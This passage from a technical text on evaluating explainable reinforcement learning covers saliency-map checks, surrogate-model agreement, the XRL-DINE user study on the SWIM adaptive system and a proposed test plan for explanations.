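An explanation can misdescribe what the agent computed, for example when a chatbot attributes a decision to traffic although costs determined it. Readers can also misunderstand an accurate explanation, as when an engineer assumes the tallest bar in a chart shows the deciding goal. A team has to test accuracy and understanding separately, because people may find an inaccurate explanation sensible or an accurate one unhelpful. Testing accuracy requires only the agent, the explanation tool and a simulator, so it makes sense to do that before recruiting participants.

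### Checking an explanation against the agent

XRL-DINE's bars show the same numbers that the overall agent adds up to choose an action, so they reflect its calculation correctly even when its predictions about the future are wrong. Many other explanations come from a separate calculation that may not match the agent's. Saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of the screen, are the best-studied example.

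Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. The papers reported further experiments for only three. One popular claim is that agents learn to aim for gaps in the bricks in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The claim is based on maps that highlight the area around a gap. If it is right, the highlighting should follow the gap when it moves. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting grew weaker in one direction and stronger in the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore it.

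In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's own figure. When the researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers, the agent played worse, by differing amounts, but the maps hardly changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in highlighting ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one of the four was statistically significant. The score did affect the agent, but the maps didn't show how.

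Atrey and colleagues propose phrasing each claim so that an experiment can refute it. Suppose a tool marks the request rate as the main influence whenever SWIM's agent lowers the dimmer. The claim to test is that the agent has learned to recognise rising traffic and lowers the dimmer in response. An engineer can replay the episode without the rise, and if the agent lowers the dimmer anyway, the claim is false. As with counterfactual states, it is better to change the simulated traffic than to overwrite one number in the state, and Atrey and colleagues moved bricks instead of blurring pixels for the same reason.

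Automatic checks take less effort but are cruder. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) applies two of them. The first, a sanity check, scrambles the network's learned weights and draws the saliency map again. If the map looks the same afterwards, it can't have been describing the learned behaviour. The second, the insertion metric, starts with a fully distorted input, restores the parts that the map ranks highest, and records how quickly the agent's confidence returns.

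For SWIM, an engineer could set all twelve variables to their averages, then restore the real values one at a time, starting with the variable ranked most important. If the agent returns to its actual choice after two or three are restored, the ranking is good, though some of the partly restored states will be impossible.

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) also objects that maps made by changing one area at a time miss combinations. If high utilisation and slow responses occur together, and either alone would make SWIM's agent add a server, the map would show neither as important.

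### Checking a simplified copy of the agent

Some tools explain a simple model, often a decision tree, that imitates the agent. The usual check is how often the two choose the same action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Race Strategy* (2025) reports 97% agreement for a tree that copies an agent deciding on each lap whether to change tyres, and to which kind. But tyre changes are so rare that, in a 57-lap race with two stops, a tree that always answered "no pit" would match the agent on 96% of laps. The paper also breaks the results down by action, which is more useful.

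SWIM has the same problem. In the published episode, the agent chose No Adaptation at seven of the 14 steps, all in a row, so a copy that always chose that action would match it from step 7 to step 13. The copy would then miss the decision to add a server, which is the one people are most likely to ask about. In the extreme case, an agent's recorded behaviour contains only one action, and a copy can match every decision without explaining anything. *ReShap* (2026) reports such behaviour from one type of agent in two Atari games, where the researchers couldn't fit one of their three simple models as a result.

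Agreement can also drop sharply in unusual conditions. *xSRL* (2024) explains agents through simplified graphs of their behaviour and measures how often the graph gives the right action. For one agent, this fell to 42.8% when an attacker interfered with the agent. An engineer should measure agreement separately for traffic surges and other rare events, because the average over a quiet month is a poor guide to them.

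Even full agreement shows only that the copy behaves like the agent, not that it does so for the same reasons. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that nobody can verify an explanation without independent knowledge of how the system works, and that we lack this knowledge for the complex networks that most need explaining. They rebuilt the Atari games console in software that reproduces the original exactly on 64 games and lets current explanation methods trace each pixel back to the program. Researchers can now test those methods on a complicated machine whose workings they know.

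A simpler version for SWIM is to replace the agent with a hand-written controller, such as one that adds a server when utilisation passes 80%, and see whether the tool finds the rule. This works only for tools that treat the agent as a black box. Maier and colleagues consider such simple systems too easy to prove much, but a tool that fails on one is still not worth testing on people.

### The XRL-DINE user study

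The main evidence on whether people understand explanations of an adaptive system comes from a study by Metzger and colleagues, in which 54 software engineers used XRL-DINE. The online questionnaire was open for 30 days in early 2023 and took each person 30 to 45 minutes. Participants first read about SWIM, its goals, the agent's actions and their typical effects, and the dashboard, then answered control questions that checked whether they had understood. Next, they completed eight single-choice tasks about 21 time steps of SWIM, with the dashboard open and the introduction still available. The survey software timed each task and shuffled the possible answers.

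The published results list the tasks by number. The second column below places each task in one of the three groups of questions, using the assignment that reproduces the published group averages.

| Task | Subject | Correct answers (of 54) | Share | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State of the system | 35 | 65% | 2:00 |
| 2 | A particular decision | 49 | 91% | 0:56 |
| 3 | State of the system | 51 | 94% | 0:47 |
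| 4 | A particular decision | 33 | 61% | 1:59 |
| 5 | A particular decision | 34 | 63% | 1:30 |
| 6 | Goals | 43 | 80% | 1:05 |
| 7 | Goals | 37 | 69% | 0:46 |
| 8 | Goals | 45 | 83% | 1:16 |
| All | | 327 of 432 | 76% | 1:17 |

Random guessing would have scored 21%. A third of the participants answered all eight questions correctly, and one answered none correctly. Those who made at least one mistake averaged about five correct answers.

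Only 22 of the 54 participants answered every control question correctly, and they scored 82% on the tasks. This implies a score of about 71% for the other 32, who had misunderstood some part of the introduction. Either the control questions were strict, or people can answer many of the tasks without fully understanding the system.

Adding up the counts gives these results for each group:

| Subject | Tasks | Correct | Correct answers per minute |
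|---|---|---|---|
| State of the system | 1, 3 | 86 of 108 (80%) | 0.77 |
| A particular decision | 2, 4, 5 | 116 of 162 (72%) | 0.57 |
| Goals | 6, 7, 8 | 125 of 162 (77%) | 0.76 |

The preprint, which is the version of the paper with these figures, gives two speeds for the decision group, 0.76 and 0.57. The counts show that 0.76 belongs to the goals group. The preprint also converts the overall average of 0.67 correct answers per minute to "2/3 of a minute" per correct task. The correct figure is one and a half minutes, an important difference for an operator who has a minute to decide.

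After the tasks, participants rated statements about the dashboard on a five-point scale. For usefulness, 64% of the ratings were positive and 15% negative. For ease of use, 53% were positive and 28% negative. Participants agreed most often that the dashboard would make their job easier (72% positive), although nearly half of them were students. Almost a third expected trouble learning to operate it, and several criticised the visualisation in their comments. The preprint states that every statement received at least 57% positive ratings, which can't be right if the average for ease of use was 53%.

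### Why two of the tasks were slow and often missed

The 72% for decisions covers tasks with very different scores. Nearly everyone solved task 2, but tasks 4 and 5 had the lowest scores of all, 62% combined, and took much longer than average. Metzger and colleagues conclude that it may be harder to see why the agent chose one action over another than to identify its goals or explain the system's state.

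This question takes several steps to answer on the dashboard. To compare two actions, a participant has to find the right time step, select it to show the bars, compare the stacked colours for both actions and work out which differences determined the choice. A participant can tell which decisions changed the system with little more than a glance along the row of actions. Task 1 was just as slow, probably partly because participants lacked practice, but lack of practice explains less of the delay by the fourth and fifth tasks.

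The relative bars and the "Uncertain Action" flag are also easy to misread, which may have led people to wrong answers. Counting how often people picked each wrong answer would help separate these causes. For example, if most chose the goal with the tallest bar, a table of differences between the two actions might fix the problem.

### What the study's design leaves open

All 54 participants had access to XRL-DINE. Metzger and colleagues decided against a comparison group because people without the tool could realistically have solved the tasks only by guessing, which would have made the comparison unfair.

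That argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. A monitoring display doesn't show how much each goal contributed to a decision, but a log of actions is enough to see which ones changed the number of servers. Participants had also read what each action typically does, so they could probably have ruled out some answers without the dashboard, which would put the true baseline above 21%. A plain display can also be hard to improve on. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), ordinary screenshots helped people predict a Pacman agent's behaviour as much as saliency maps did.

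A fairer comparison would give everyone some help. For example, one group could have the full dashboard and another a different tool or only some of the dashboard's parts. Metzger and colleagues suggest comparing XRL-DINE with the two methods it combines, reward decomposition and interestingness elements. This would show whether the flags add anything to the bars.

Metzger and colleagues added a control group without XRL-DINE for the 2024 journal version, bringing the total to 73 engineers. They also recorded how confident participants were in their answers and how they used the dashboard. The per-task counts above come from the earlier version, which had 54 participants. If those 54 became the treatment group, the control group had only 19 members and nobody was assigned at random. Either way, the new comparison is between XRL-DINE and nothing, so it still can't show whether a simpler tool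 would do as well.

Other limits apply to both the participants and the material:

- Of the 54, 82% were students or researchers and 11% (six people) worked in industry. The analysis found no significant differences by degree or job, but with so few people from industry it could hardly have found one. No one was an operator on shift, with alarms going off and other work to do.
- Another 23 people started the questionnaire without finishing it, and the analysis leaves them out. If some of them gave up because the dashboard confused them, the 76% is too high.
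- The excerpt came from one system with fixed thresholds for the flags, after the agent's behaviour had settled. Participants never had to cope with an agent that changed its policy while they were watching.
- There was no planted fault to find. XRL-DINE's main purpose is debugging, but the tasks asked people to read the agent's reasons, not to judge whether the reward function was wrong or to repair it.

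### A controlled test of reward bars and saliency maps

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) did compare parts of an interface. The study divided 124 students with no background in AI, most of them experienced players of strategy games, among four versions. The first showed bars for each type of reward, much like XRL-DINE's, the second showed saliency maps, the third showed both, and the fourth showed only the game and the score.

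The researchers built a simple game in which the agent had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted the target, then saw what the agent did, along with the explanation assigned to their group. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Taken together, the two groups with reward bars did significantly better than the two without (p = 0.012). The advantage of saliency maps was smaller and not significant at the usual level (p = 0.086).

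The most relevant result for debugging concerns a fault that nobody had planted. The agent had learned with Sarsa and had sometimes attacked its own side at random during training, so it still predicted heavy penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking an enemy and no longer exploring. Its actions didn't reveal this fault, but eight participants noticed it, all of whom had seen the reward bars. This supports showing values by channel, though roughly seven in eight of the people with bars missed the fault or didn't mention it.

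No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, however, and the best explanation varied from one decision to the next. For four decisions, at least three quarters of the people without any explanation predicted correctly, so there was little left to explain. For two others, where the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. Everyone who had only the reward bars got one of these two wrong, because the answer depended on the weight the agent gave to its own health, which the maps showed more clearly.

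At three further points, people with both kinds of explanation did worst and people with none did best. Some people with both tried to account for everything they had seen, while those with none used a simple rule that happened to work. At every decision, people with both also took longer than the combined delays from the bars and the maps would predict. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups together.

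Anderson and colleagues collected both descriptions and predictions. The fullest interface would have looked clearly best if they had collected only descriptions, but it might have looked useless if they had collected only predictions. An engineer repairing a reward function needs the kind of understanding that the descriptions measured, while an operator needs to predict the next action, which more panels may make harder.

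### How rarely researchers measure what people can do

Studies of this kind are uncommon. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which shares its title with Saulières's later survey, found user studies in only 12 of 49 papers, and some of those studies asked whether people believed an explanation was useful without checking whether it was. Operators need explanations to make better decisions, but Dorsch and Moll (2025) reviewed work published from 2017 to 2025 and found that researchers rarely measure whether explanations improve decisions.

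*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues for measuring what people do, such as whether they can debug an agent or work alongside it, and keeping ratings as a complement. Ratings matter because engineers won't open a tool they dislike, but the people who were confident and wrong about Ms. Pacman's goals show that ratings are weak evidence of accuracy.

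*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a study that a small team could use as a model. Seventy people, randomly assigned to work with explanations (37) or without (33), tried to find out what had caused an agent to fail. The median session took 21 minutes. The study had four separate hypotheses, set in advance, about accuracy, satisfaction, trust and mental effort. A tool that people like but can't use would pass on satisfaction but fail on accuracy.

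### A test plan for an adaptive system

The following plan combines these ideas for a team that runs a system like SWIM and has a simulator.

1. Check the explanations first. Replay a sample of decisions with the claimed cause removed, and count how often the agent's choice changes. Report ordinary and unusual conditions separately. Fix the tool before involving people, or their mistakes will be impossible to interpret.

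2. Take the tasks from questions that engineers and operators have really asked, including ones the tool wasn't built for. Work out the right answers from the code, the log and simulator runs, not from the dashboard. If the answer key comes from the dashboard, the test measures only whether people can read it. "The tool can't tell me" should be a possible answer, and sometimes the right one.

3. Plant an error in the reward function. A good candidate is to swap the two dimmer terms in the revenue formula, so that the agent earns more by leaving optional content out. On a busy day, the result looks like an ordinary sacrifice of revenue for speed. The explanation gives it away, because the revenue channel favours Decrease Dimmer, an action that should cost money. Include a sound agent too, so that people who suspect a fault everywhere don't score well.

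4. Assign people at random to at least three groups: the monitoring display and action log they already use, the same display with reward bars, and the full tool. Give every group the same training and the same time. Ask them to find the fault, say which part of the formula causes it and propose a repair, then retrain the agent with that repair to see whether it works.

5. Recruit enough people. If half of the control group would find the fault and 80% of the people with the tool would, a comparison needs about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures are 60% and 80%, it needs about 80. Few companies have that many engineers to spare, so a smaller study should give each person several different faults, and its results should include the uncertainty.

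6. Record confidence beside every answer, along with the time taken. Then compare how often people were right when they were sure and when they weren't. An explanation that raises accuracy from 60% to 70% but leaves people certain of nearly everything may do more harm than good, because they will stop checking.

7. Score predictions by how far off they are. In the worked example, someone who expects Add Server when the agent does nothing has picked an action worth only 0.3 less. Someone who expects Remove Server is off by 1.9 and has probably misunderstood the agent.

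8. Test operators separately, at live speed and with other work to do. Show them proposed actions, some of which would turn out badly, and have them approve or reject each one. Count the bad actions they let through and the good ones they block, since a tool that only makes people more suspicious will reduce the first number and raise the second.

9. Repeat part of the test after the agent has learned a new policy, with the same people. Mix in a few explanations from the old policy. Operators who accept those without noticing that they no longer match the agent's behaviour need a clearer warning on the display.

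The first three steps need no special recruitment and would already expose many faults in a tool. Step 8 is the hardest to arrange, but it is the only one that measures whether the people responsible for a running system make better decisions with explanations than without them.
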